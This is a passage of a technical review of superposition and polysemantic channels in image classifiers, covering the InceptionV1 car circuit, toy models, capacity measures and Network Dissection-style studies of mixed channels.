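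If the terrier is on the left of the photograph and the car is on the right, far enough apart that neither affects the other's activation vector, the vectors are (4, 0, 0, 0) on the left and (2, 2, 2, 2) on the right. The next layer applies the same detectors to each position separately. After subtracting 2 from each readout, it detects only a terrier on the left and only a car on the right. Separating the objects therefore avoids the errors that occurred when they shared a position.

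This works only because a ReLU comes before the network combines the positions. InceptionV1 averages each channel over the whole image shortly before computing its class scores. Averaging the left and right vectors directly would give (3, 1, 1, 1), and both sums would be 3, making them indistinguishable, like the two sixes in the table. The layers between mixed4d and that average therefore have to remove the interference first.

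Distance between the dog and the car also helps less if a later channel has a wide window. Suppose a terrier channel weights the centre position by 1 and the neighbouring position by 0.5. Before any subtraction, a terrier at the centre and a car next to it give 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, compared with 6 if both are at the centre and 4 if the car is outside the window. The layer would therefore have difficulty with a photograph of a dog looking out of a car window, because the two are so close together.

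### What Olah and colleagues didn't test

Olah and colleagues say that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when they edit its weights. They plan to test this on the dog-head circuit. For the car circuit, they report no weight edits or ablations (switching off a channel and measuring the effect). They also don't quantify the strength of the connections to the dog channels or describe how they searched mixed4d for a pure car channel.

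The essay also doesn't show a later channel that recovers the car feature. It describes retrieving the dog feature, but if later layers can recover only that, the network has discarded the car feature rather than stored it. Channel 4e:55 would be a natural place to look, since it is in the next layer and responds to car fronts, but the essay doesn't say whether its car response comes through the dog channels.

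Even a successful readout would not show how many features the channels carry. Three dog channels might carry two dog features and one car feature, in which case the axes would only be mixed, as with fur and water. The invented example has superposition because it has five features in four channels, but nobody has counted the features in the real channels.

Olah and colleagues list superposition among the recurring patterns they have seen in InceptionV1 and other networks. They call these patterns circuit motifs, a term from systems biology. Their other two examples are unioning over cases, as in the dog-head circuit, and equivariance, in which the weights rotate along with the feature, as in curve detectors. They expect motifs to become more important in the long run than individual circuits. But for superposition they describe only this one circuit and don't report how many similar ones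 they found, so readers can't tell whether the car circuit is typical or just the clearest case.

### Other explanations for the weights

A dog channel might use cars as context. Dogs ride in cars and stand next to them, so a nearby car could change how likely it is that a blurred shape is a dog. In that case, the connection from the car detector to the dog channel would help the network detect dogs, and later layers would not use the dog channel's response to cars.

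The connections might also have no function. *Visualizing Weights* reports that channels usually have a long tail of small weights, and that nobody knows how much these matter. Researchers usually examine the largest weights, but in a layer with many dog channels, some of the larger weights will connect to dog channels by chance. If 30% of the channels in mixed4d detected dogs, three channels drawn at random would all be dog channels about 3% of the time. Chance would then be an unlikely explanation if the three channels in the diagram were a random sample, but they are illustrations. *Visualizing Weights* does suggest that small weights in general may hide something important, and takes polysemantic channels as a hint of this.

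Another possibility is that the mixing happens in the bottleneck. If cars and dog snouts share a bottleneck channel, any filter that uses it to detect snouts also picks up some of the car signal. That would still be a form of sharing, but the dog channels in mixed4d would receive the mixed signal from the bottleneck and might not use the car part. Comparing the 1×1 weights from 4c:447 with those from the dog channels of mixed4c would show whether they feed the same bottleneck channels.

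Ablating only the connections from 4c:447 to the dog channels could distinguish superposition from context and from weights that serve no function. Researchers could run the network twice on each photograph, once normally and once with 4c:447 set to zero. They would then copy the dog channels' values from the second run into the first, leave the rest of mixed4d unchanged, and measure how the class scores change. As a control, they would repeat this with randomly chosen channels that receive equally strong input from 4c:447. Editing a single weight wouldn't isolate these connections, because all the filters in a branch share the bottleneck.

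| If the connections | Photographs of cars without dogs | Photographs of dogs with cars |
|---|---|---|
| store cars in the dog channels | Car scores fall more than in the control | Car scores fall, and dog scores may become more accurate |
| supply context for detecting dogs | Car scores barely change | Dog scores change, and probably become less accurate |
| have no function | No more change than in the control | No more change than in the control |

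The photographs without dogs are the most informative, because if car scores fell on them, later layers must have been using the dog channels to recognize cars. The result could also be mixed, since the same connection could both store information about cars and provide context.

Researchers could also try the reverse and add the car pattern to the dog channels at a position with neither a car nor a dog. If the pattern represents cars, the car scores should rise. Adding the same total amount to only one dog channel should affect those scores less.

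No one seems to have published a replication of the car circuit, or any experiment of this kind on it. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* studied the same network in 2024, but in its early layers, long before mixed4c. Olah says in his talk that superposition is hard to study directly in real networks, and that the evidence from large ones is suggestive. He puts more weight on toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial data, because researchers decide what the features are in them.

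## A small trained model of features sharing dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained toy models to test whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They could count the features they had generated and read each one's direction from the trained weights.

### Twenty features in five dimensions

Each input is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list $x$ into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then tries to restore it:

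$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the weight table $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. The decoder reads $h$ along the same directions, adds a constant $b_i$ to each reading and replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the loss

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

The importance $I_i$ weights the error on feature $i$ in the loss. In an ImageNet classifier, a floppy-ear detector might have high importance because many of the classes are dog breeds.

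In one of the main runs, the network has to fit 20 features into 5 dimensions, and each feature is 70% as important as the one before. A baseline without the ReLU gives the five most important features a dimension each and drops the other fifteen. The version with the ReLU does the same if every feature is always active. As the features become sparser, it also stores some of the others, in directions that overlap. The less important features share dimensions first, initially in pairs that point in exactly opposite directions. At high sparsity, every feature shares dimensions. A run with 80 features and 20 dimensions gives similar results.

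Consider a run with five features in two dimensions. If the features are dense, the network stores only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

The loss explains why this takes both sparsity and a ReLU. When features are very sparse, few inputs contain two at once, so the inputs with a single active feature matter most. If that feature has strength 1, the loss is

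$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2.$$

The first sum is the loss from failing to represent features, and the second is the loss from interference. Suppose two equally important features share one dimension, and $b$ is zero. With weights 1 and 0, the network misses the second feature, which adds 1 to the loss. With weights 1 and −1, it represents both, and each produces a reading of −1 for the other. The ReLU turns these readings into zeros, so the total loss is 0. Without the ReLU, each false reading adds 1, for a total of 2. Smaller weights of 0.71 and −0.71 only reduce this to 1, the same as dropping a feature. Elhage and colleagues point out that without a nonlinear step, representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the loss.

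### Two features in one dimension

The opposite pair can be worked out exactly. Shi and colleagues simplify it by making each feature present (1) with probability $p$ and absent (0) otherwise, independently of the other. The network stores the difference $h = f_1 - f_2$. The ReLU decoder outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ for feature 1 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ for feature 2.

| Present | Probability | Stored number | ReLU decoder reports | Best linear estimate of feature 1 |
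|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $(1-p)^2$ | 0 | Neither | $p$ |
| Feature 1 only | $p(1-p)$ | 1 | Feature 1 | $p+0.5$ |
| Feature 2 only | $p(1-p)$ | −1 | Feature 2 | $p-0.5$ |
| Both | $p^2$ | 0 | Neither | $p$ |

The ReLU decoder is wrong only if both features are present. No other decoder could do better at telling that case from an empty input, because the stored number is 0 in both. For each feature, the mean squared error is therefore $p^2$. The feature's variance is $p(1-p)$, so the share of the variance that the decoder explains is

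$$R^2 = 1-\frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1-\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is 75% for features that are present a fifth of the time and 99% for features that are present 1% of the time.

For the best linear estimate, the share is the squared correlation between the feature and the stored number. The two features are independent, so the covariance of $f_1$ and $h$ is just the variance of $f_1$, while the variance of $h$ is twice that:

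$$R^2 = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)\cdot 2p(1-p)} = \frac12.$$

The value of $p$ cancels out, so half of the variation in the stored number comes from the other feature, however rare both are. Estimating feature 1 requires a slope of 1 on the positive side, where feature 1 appears, and a slope of 0 on the negative side, where feature 2 appears. A linear estimate has only one slope, and the best compromise is one half. A ReLU has the required slope on each side.

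A linear probe, which looks for a feature by fitting a weighted sum of activations, would therefore explain only half of the variance of a feature that the next layer could recover almost perfectly, so a mediocre score doesn't show that the feature is absent.

How rare the features must be for sharing to reduce the error depends on the baseline. Shi and colleagues compare the pair with a network that stores only feature 1 and always reports feature 2 as absent. That network has an error of $p$, against $2p^2$ for the pair, so sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one half. If the network instead outputs the average value of feature 2, its error falls to $p(1-p)$, and sharing is better only if $p$ is below one third.

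Elhage and colleagues mapped the same choice by training networks. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and how often the features were active from always to 1% of the time, and trained ten networks at each combination. The second feature was either missing, alone in the dimension, or paired with the first. A calculation of the losses shows that the boundaries between these outcomes are sharp because the best arrangement switches where two loss curves cross. Shi and colleagues cite a fourth outcome, which Tom McGrath described in a comment published with the original paper. When both features are important and not sparse, both weights can settle near +0.71, so the network stores something like the sum of the two features and can't distinguish them.

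More dimensions allow arrangements other than opposite pairs. For example, three directions in a plane can be 120 degrees apart, so that each pair overlaps by −0.5. If only one feature is active, the other two get negative readings, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the decoder recovers all three features exactly. If all three are active at equal strength, their vectors cancel, and the result is the same as for an input with no active features.

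In the pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap by +0.31, so an active feature produces positive readings for its neighbours, which a ReLU doesn't remove. The trained networks reduce these readings with a slightly negative $b$ and compensate with longer direction vectors. Removing them completely would make weak features read too low. If the constants are set so that a feature at strength 1 reads as 1 and its neighbours read as 0, a feature at strength 0.5 reads as only 0.28, and anything weaker than 0.31 reads as 0.

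### Why there is room for so many directions

Five directions in a plane have to overlap a lot, but in hundreds of dimensions far more than five can be nearly at right angles, because even randomly chosen directions usually overlap little. If every direction in $m$ dimensions has entries of $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$, with each sign chosen by a coin toss, the overlap of two directions is a sum of $m$ terms, each $+1/m$ or $-1/m$. Most of these terms cancel, so the overlap typically has size $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is about 0.04 in 512 dimensions.

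Large overlaps are also extremely rare. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random terms, the probability that two such directions overlap by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. A set of $N$ directions has fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of pairs above the limit is less than $N^2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. If this is at most 1, some choice of signs must produce no such pair at all. There is therefore room for at least

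$$N = e^{m\varepsilon^2/4}$$

directions. For 512 dimensions and a limit of 0.3, that is about 100,000. Doubling the number of dimensions squares the result, to about 10 billion.

Even when a layer has room for the directions, a later layer may be unable to read the features, because interference adds up. With overlaps of 0.3, four active features can produce a false reading of 1.2 for a fifth, more than the fifth would produce alone at strength 1. The number of features active at once therefore matters more than the total number of features. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that can read every combination of $k$ active features needs a width that grows almost as fast as $k^2$. A decoder that searches for the sparsest combination consistent with the activations can work with a width roughly proportional to $k$. A convolutional layer applies one linear map and then a ReLU,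 so it fits neither case, and the survey gives no general width for it.

### Fractions of a dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat a layer's dimensions as a budget. They define the capacity of feature $i$, the fraction of a dimension it takes up, as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

The sum includes the feature itself, so a feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features pointing in opposite directions have a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each. Three features at 120 degrees to one another have 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 each, and five features arranged in a regular pentagon have 2/5 each. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions.

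Elhage and colleagues use an equivalent measure. They trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The average fraction of a dimension per stored feature stayed at one half over a wide range of sparsities, because storing features in opposite pairs was so effective. They had expected it to fall smoothly as sparsity rose. The values for single features clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, which correspond to tetrahedra, triangles, pairs, pentagons and square antiprisms. They suspect that this regularity is partly a quirk of their model.

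The budget explains why some features share dimensions and others don't. Giving a feature more capacity reduces the loss. In the best allocation, this marginal gain is the same for all features with partial capacity, since otherwise moving a little capacity from one to another would reduce the loss further. A very important feature has a higher marginal gain than these even when it has a full dimension, so it doesn't share that dimension. A very unimportant feature has a lower marginal gain even at zero capacity, so the network doesn't represent it. Sharing also requires diminishing returns. If each increase in capacity helped more than the last, it would be best to give one feature a full dimension before giving any capacity to the next.

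Scherlis and colleagues solve this exactly for a network that squares its units' values instead of applying a ReLU. The task is to compute the sum of $v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

$$(k-1)\sum_i\big(\lVert W_i\rVert^2-v_i\big)^2 + 2\sum_{i\neq j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2.$$

The number $k$ is the kurtosis, the average of $x_i^4$, which is high for a feature that is usually near zero and occasionally large. The first term penalizes errors in how strongly the network represents each feature, and the second penalizes interference. A higher kurtosis gives the first term more weight, so interference becomes relatively cheap. For $k$ above 3, the value for a bell curve, the best capacity is

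$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\,\frac{v_i}{\lambda}-\frac{2}{k-3},$$

cut off at 0 and 1, with $\lambda$ chosen so that the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. For $k$ of 3 or less, every feature gets a full dimension or nothing.

In an invented example, a model has two dimensions and four features with importances 1.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and each feature has a kurtosis of 11. Then $\lambda$ is 1, and the formula becomes $1.25v_i - 0.25$. The first feature gets a full dimension, the middle two get half a dimension each, and the last gets none. If a feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes one of two opposite values, its kurtosis is one divided by the probability that it is active. A kurtosis of 11 then means the feature is active one time in eleven, and the threshold of 3 corresponds to one time in three.

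The same features share dimensions in both models, but the shapes differ. In the model with squares, all the sharing features form one large group without the small polygons, which is another reason not to expect pentagons in a classifier.

### When a unit holds one feature

This doesn't show whether each unit of the hidden layer represents one feature or several. In the first toy model, that question has no meaningful answer, because the output depends only on the overlaps between feature directions, and rotating all the directions together leaves those overlaps unchanged. Training therefore doesn't favor aligning features with individual units.

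A ReLU on each hidden unit, like those on convolutional channels, removes this freedom. Elhage and colleagues added one to each hidden unit of a network with ten features and five units, trained the network a thousand times at each sparsity level, and examined the version with the lowest loss. With dense features, each unit represented one feature. With sparser features, some units represented several features while others still represented one, and as sparsity increased further, every unit represented several. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that copying the input doesn't require a ReLU in the hidden layer, and that training tends to find weights that make it irrelevant.

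"Toy Models of Superposition" also trains a network to compute the absolute value of each feature, a task that requires a nonlinear hidden layer. Features range from −1 to 1. One unit can handle a feature's positive values and another its negative ones, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. With three features and six units, training found this solution. With 100 features and 40 units, dense features again produced units that each responded to a single feature, and the network computed the absolute values of only some features. With sparser features, it computed the absolute values of more features than it had units, so a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them.

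At intermediate sparsity, the units for the most important features were mostly pure. Many other units had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for secondary features. Nearly all of such a unit's strongest activations come from the main feature, and the secondary features appear only among its weaker activations. A classifier channel with weights like these would look pure to anyone who checked only its top dataset examples.

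Some mixed units were paired with a second unit that corrected their errors. In the pattern that Elhage and colleagues describe, a unit takes in feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −1/2, and passes its value to the output for A with weight 1/2 and to the output for B with weight 2. When A is active, A's output correctly receives 2 × 1/2 = 1 times A's value, but B's output receives an error of 2 × 2 = 4 times A's value. When B is active, the error in A's output is only 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 the size of B's value. The second unit strongly inhibits B's output whenever A is active, and the final ReLU sets the resulting negative number to zero. Read alone, the second unit's weights would be misleading in the same way as the correcting weight in the 4e:55 example.

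Which features share dimensions depends on how often they occur together. Elhage and colleagues created groups of features that always appear together, like the fur, ears and eyes of an animal. Where there was room, training placed the members of a group at right angles to one another, and they overlapped with members of other groups instead. Features that never appeared together tended to point in opposite directions. These results fit the car circuit, in which a car feature shares channels with dog features. If there was too little room for two features that usually occur together, the network stored their sum and lost the difference between them.

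### Mixed channels without superposition

A layer can also have mixed channels for reasons unrelated to a shortage of dimensions. One is a different choice of axes, as in the example of fur and water. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this explanation to the image classifier ResNet-50, where one unit near the output responds to lipstick and wild boars and another to hedge mazes and toy terriers. It attributes such mixtures to the fact that one can describe the same vector in different coordinates.

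That fact alone doesn't explain why training would produce mixed axes in a layer whose ReLU makes the axes matter. In many cases, the ReLU also rules out a rotation like the one of fur and water, because such a rotation needs negative channel values.

Two channels can also mix two features. If fur has the direction (1, 0.5) and water has (0.5, 1), the directions overlap and both channels respond to both features. But subtracting half of channel 2 from channel 1 and multiplying by 4/3 recovers fur exactly, and the same works for water with the channels swapped. Elhage and colleagues wouldn't count this as superposition, because the two channels carry only two features. A channel like this would produce the same dataset examples and feature visualizations as one in a layer with more features than channels.

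The post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* adds two possibilities. A layer might represent a feature nonlinearly, so that no single direction corresponds to it, or the layer might represent combinations of properties without having separate features.

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) showed that mixed units can also form by accident. Its network resembles the first toy model but has at least as many units as features, so it could give every feature its own unit. Training also penalizes the sum of the absolute weights. At the start, each feature has small random weights to all units. Training then increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces all weights by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until each feature is left with only the unit that happened to have its largest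 starting weight.

Sometimes two features have the same strongest unit. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere, and the larger one displaces the other. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU separates them, as in the two-feature example. Sharing the unit then adds no loss, so training does not push the weights to undo it.

With $m$ units, two given features have the same strongest unit with probability $1/m$, and opposite signs half of the time. The $n$ features form about $n^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of mixed units is about $n^2/(4m)$. For 256 features, that is 64 mixed units in a layer of 256 and still 4 in a layer of 4,096. The trained networks closely matched this prediction. Lecomte and colleagues also found that noise in the units can have a similar effect to the penalty.

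Two of the model's assumptions make it hard to tell how common such accidents are in a classifier. First, each training input contains only one feature, so an accidental pair never causes an error. If features sometimes occurred together, training would favor separating them. Second, a harmless pair needs a unit that can be negative for one feature and positive for the other, but a channel can't be negative after its ReLU.

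In principle, retraining could help distinguish accidental pairings from superposition. Accidental pairings should differ each time a network starts from new random weights, but in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the groupings depended strongly on which features occur together, which is a property of the data. If separately trained classifiers kept producing channels that respond to both cats and cars, chance at initialization would be an unlikely explanation.

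Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured the separate contributions of rotation, training noise and limited capacity to the mixed units of a trained network. Toy models show that superposition can produce such units, but we can't use them to determine what fraction of the mixed channels in InceptionV1 superposition accounts for.

### From lists of features to positions in an image

The toy networks take lists of features as input, with no image or positions. But their encoder, $h = Wx$, does the same arithmetic as a 1×1 convolution at a single position before its ReLU. InceptionV1's bottlenecks are 1×1 convolutions, so they are the part of the network most like the toy model. This is consistent with their channels often being polysemantic.

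Since a convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere, each position counts as a separate input. Elhage and colleagues justify their sparse data by pointing out that most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, curve or dog head. A feature can be much rarer across positions than across photographs. For example, if dog heads appear in 10% of photographs and cover 10 of the 200 positions in each of those, they are present at only 0.5% of all positions. In the formula for the two-feature pair, lowering the frequency from 10% to 0.5% raises the share of variance that the ReLU decoder explains from 89% to 99.5%.

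The advantage disappears in layers after the average over the whole image, where the relevant sparsity is per photograph. The lipstick and wild boar unit of ResNet-50 is in such a layer. Even before the averaging, positions aren't independent inputs, because neighbouring windows overlap and the parts of one animal appear close together.

The toy model is also trained on an easier task than a classifier. Its loss rewards restoring every feature in proportion to a given importance, whereas a classifier only has to choose the right label and may discard anything that doesn't help. In a classifier, a feature's importance would depend on what the later layers do with it. The toy model therefore can't show whether mixed4d stores car features in its dog channels or whether some of the car signal merely leaks into them.

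Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expect real networks to show superposition and to contain both pure and mixed units. They think the link they found between superposition and vulnerability to adversarial attacks may also carry over, but they are much less confident that the geometry will.

The largest unknown is how many features a real network has. Elhage and colleagues built their toy model with more features than dimensions. For real networks, they tentatively define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit, and they admit this definition is slightly circular. If a layer of InceptionV1 had fewer useful features than channels, a shortage of channels couldn't explain why some of them are polysemantic.

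## Counting mixed channels across whole layers

Measuring how common mixed channels are in real classifiers requires a random sample of channels and a way to decide which are mixed. Toy models and single cases, like the channel for cats and cars, can't show this. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) met both requirements in its study of the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

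### Fitting a formula to a channel

Their method extends one by Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. It relies on Broden, a collection of photographs with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them pixel by pixel. For each channel, Network Dissection finds the activation level that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole collection. It enlarges the channel's map to the size of the photograph and marks the region $M$ above that level. It then compares this region with the region $L$ that carries a given label, using the intersection over union (IoU):

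$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M\cap L|}{|M\cup L|}.$$

Both areas are totals over the collection. The label with the highest IoU becomes the channel's description.

One label can't describe a channel with two subjects, so Mu and Andreas join labels with AND, OR and NOT. With 1,105 concepts, there are far too many formulas to try them all. Their search keeps the ten best formulas, extends each by one concept, and repeats until the formulas reach ten concepts. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that this can miss the best formula, though a full search in the same setting would take $2.8\times10^{14}$ operations.

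In an invented example, a channel's region covers 100 pixels. Cats cover 200 pixels, 40 of them inside the region, so "cat" has an IoU of 40/260 = 0.15. Cars cover another 150 pixels, 35 of them inside. The formula "cat OR car" scores 75/375 = 0.20, so the search ranks it above "cat". Adding a concept with OR raises the score if the ratio of pixels added inside the region to pixels added outside is higher than the current IoU. For cars, this ratio is 35/115 = 0.30. If the current IoU is only 0.05, one pixel inside for every 19 outside is enough, so the search easily adds weakly related concepts to a formula that fits poorly.

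For channel 106 of the real network, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Combining three concepts raised the IoU to 0.12, and combining ten raised it to 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes pitches, baseball fields and courts for tennis, volleyball and badminton, but excludes football fields and railings. The channel seems to detect sports fields in general, and "bullring" was the closest label available. Across the layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten.

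These scores are low partly because of how the method works. The channel's region covers only about 0.5% of all pixels, so a concept that covers 5% can't score above 0.1 even if it contains the whole region. Scene labels cover entire photographs, while a channel may respond to just one part of the scene. But Mu and Andreas say that considerable behaviour remains unexplained, perhaps because of noise or because Broden lacks the right concepts.

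### Forty channels out of 128

Mu and Andreas randomly sampled 128 of the layer's 512 channels and inspected each one's ten-concept formula by hand. They judged that 88 channels (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 40 (31%) were polysemantic, firing for at least some unrelated concepts. The sampling error is about 7 percentage points either way.

The search for formulas is automatic, but a person still has to decide whether the concepts in a formula belong together. For 50 of the 88 meaningful channels, the decision was easy because the words were related, such as different kinds of tower. Another ten had formulas that narrow a concept, such as water or rivers that aren't blue. The other 28 had formulas whose words look unrelated. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" makes sense only to someone who notices that all three have vertical rails, for which Broden has no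 label. A stricter judge who counted these 28 as mixed would find 68 mixed channels out of 128, or 53%.

A longer formula can hide what its concepts have in common. The best single label for channel 32 is "red", with an IoU of 0.045. The best three-concept formula is "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring", which scores 0.058 and doesn't mention the colour. Mu and Andreas recognized the channel as a detector of red things, but a reader who saw only the three-concept formula would probably have called it polysemantic. Channel 21 fires for bookcases, fire stations and garage doors, and Mu and Andreas did call it polysemantic. All three have rows of rectangular panels, so another judge might have disagreed.

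Even at the lower figure of 31% mixed channels, an explanation of a decision that names three channels chosen at random would include at least one mixed channel 67% of the time (1 − 0.69³). The channels that contribute most to a class aren't a random sample, so the rate for them could be higher or lower.

### An igloo in a corridor

Mu and Andreas also tested whether the formulas predict errors. The layer they studied is the last one before the class scores, so the weights show directly which channels support which class. One channel that supports "clean room" also has ice and igloos in its formula. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". One would expect this error if the channel's signal doesn't distinguish igloos from clean rooms.

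The igloo didn't have this effect across the other networks tested, which suggests that the association is specific to this network. A different edit did work in many of them. A channel for water that isn't blue supports "swimming hole", and making the water blue changed the answer to "grotto". Mu and Andreas attribute this to a bias in the training photographs.

Mu and Andreas also varied the size and position of the pasted objects. The igloo worked quite reliably unless it was too small, but pasting a cradle into a street to get "fire escape" was less reliable. The cradle example uses the channel for vertical rails, which they don't consider polysemantic. A channel with one coherent but very general meaning can therefore cause the same kind of error as a mixed one.

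These examples show that a formula can help find a network's mistakes. They are weaker evidence about the channel itself, because a pasted igloo changes many channels at once, and nobody switched off the clean-room channel to see whether the error disappeared. Mu and Andreas chose the examples by hand and give no success rate across channels. They also warn against treating the formulas as causal proof.

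They also found that the network tended to be more accurate on inputs that activated channels with a higher IoU (a correlation of 0.31). This doesn't show that mixed channels cause errors, because a mixed channel can also have a high IoU if a formula such as "cat OR car" fits it well.

### How the threshold and the concept list change the count

The 0.5% threshold limits the formulas to a channel's strongest responses. Suppose a collection has a million positions, with cats at 16,000 and cars at 20,000. A channel responds strongly at 4,000 of the cat positions and less strongly at 6,000 of the car positions. At the 0.5% threshold, its region has 5,000 positions, 4,000 with cats and 1,000 with cars. Doubling the threshold to 1% adds the other 5,000 car positions.

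| Positions in the region | IoU of "cat" | IoU of "car" | IoU of "cat OR car" | Best formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.14 | cat |
| Top 1% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.28 | cat OR car |

The same channel would count as a pure cat detector in the first row and as mixed in the second. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, address this problem by dividing a channel's activations into several ranges and fitting a formula to each. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, secondary features appeared only among a unit's weaker activations, which suggests that a count made this way would find more mixed channels than the original method.

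Gaps in the list of concepts can make the count of mixed channels too high or too low. A missing concept can make a coherent channel look mixed, as "vertical rails" almost did, or hide a channel's second subject, because a formula can only include labelled concepts. Bau and colleagues asked people whether Network Dissection's labels fitted channels that people had already managed to describe. In a scene-trained AlexNet, 71% of the labels fitted in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, because Broden has too few concepts for simple colours and textures.

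*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) lets users choose the concepts and uses a model instead of human labels to mark the regions. Users can add concepts after seeing the first formulas. Adding "vertical rails", for example, might replace a list of three objects with a single concept. Two people who examined the same network with different concept lists could therefore report different shares of mixed channels.

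### Are channels better than arbitrary directions?

Counting mixed channels is only interesting if channels are special in some way. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, doubted that they are. They compared the held-out images $x$ that most activated a single unit with those that had the largest $\phi(x)\cdot v$, where $\phi(x)$ is the layer's activation vector and $v$ is a random direction. In a network for handwritten digits, the top images for one random direction were digits with a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs for random directions also had much in common. They concluded that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole and that single units are no better than random directions for studying it.

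Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. They counted how many different concepts matched at least one channel with an IoU above 0.04. They then applied a random rotation to the activation vectors, which makes each new axis a mixture of all the old channels, and counted again. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts. Smaller rotations reduced the count by less. The next layer can undo a rotation, so the network could still classify exactly as well as before.

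The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests differ in difficulty. Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye whether a small set of top images looked alike. Bau and colleagues required a direction to match a labelled concept over the top 0.5% of positions, which would be 8,450 positions in 10,000 photographs with 169 positions each. The ten photographs that score highest along a random direction can look alike even when the ones just below them show a jumble of subjects. Bolukbasi and colleagues' result for random directions in BERT suggests that the first test is easy to pass.

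Szegedy and colleagues considered each direction separately, while Bau and colleagues counted distinct concepts across the whole layer. If many rotated axes matched the same few concepts, the number of distinct concepts would fall even though each axis still had a label.

At least for this layer, the rotation test rules out one explanation for mixed channels, which is that training left the features on arbitrary axes, as in the example of fur and water. A random rotation would then have replaced one arbitrary set of axes with another, and the count should have stayed about the same. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the longer follow-up, describes units as "significantly more interpretable than expected for a basis of the representation space".

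Most channels could still be mixed despite this result, because Bau and colleagues used only the best label for each channel. A channel for cats and cars would count as a detector of one or the other. Random directions are also a weak baseline. In 256 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of only about 0.06 with any given channel, so it mixes a little of almost everything. The terrier channel in the earlier example, which also carried a half-strength car signal, would be much easier to label than a random direction. Superposition is therefore compatible with the rotation result, as long as each feature is concentrated on a few channels. A better test would compare channels with directions found by a search instead of random ones.

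### What people can predict about a channel

Another way to study a whole network is to ask people to predict what its units will do. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, did this for 767 units in nine networks, including InceptionV1. They drew the units at random, choosing a layer first so that wide layers wouldn't dominate. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly, then predicted which of two new photographs would activate it more. About 30 people judged each unit, and the published dataset has more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all quality checks.

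Participants were right about 80% of the time when the reference images were photographs, against 50% for guessing, and did worse with feature visualizations. The networks ranged from 6.8 to 89 million weights, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Zimmermann and colleagues found little difference between the networks, and the newer designs ConvNeXt and ViT did slightly worse than InceptionV1. They had thought that larger networks might be easier to understand, because they could give more features a unit of their own.

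In the main test, the two new photographs were the most extreme available. For two networks, the researchers repeated the test with photographs from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation and kept the same reference images. Accuracy had already fallen sharply at the 99th percentile, where it was close to chance with feature visualizations. People had learned something about a unit's peak responses from the reference images, but not much about its usual behaviour.

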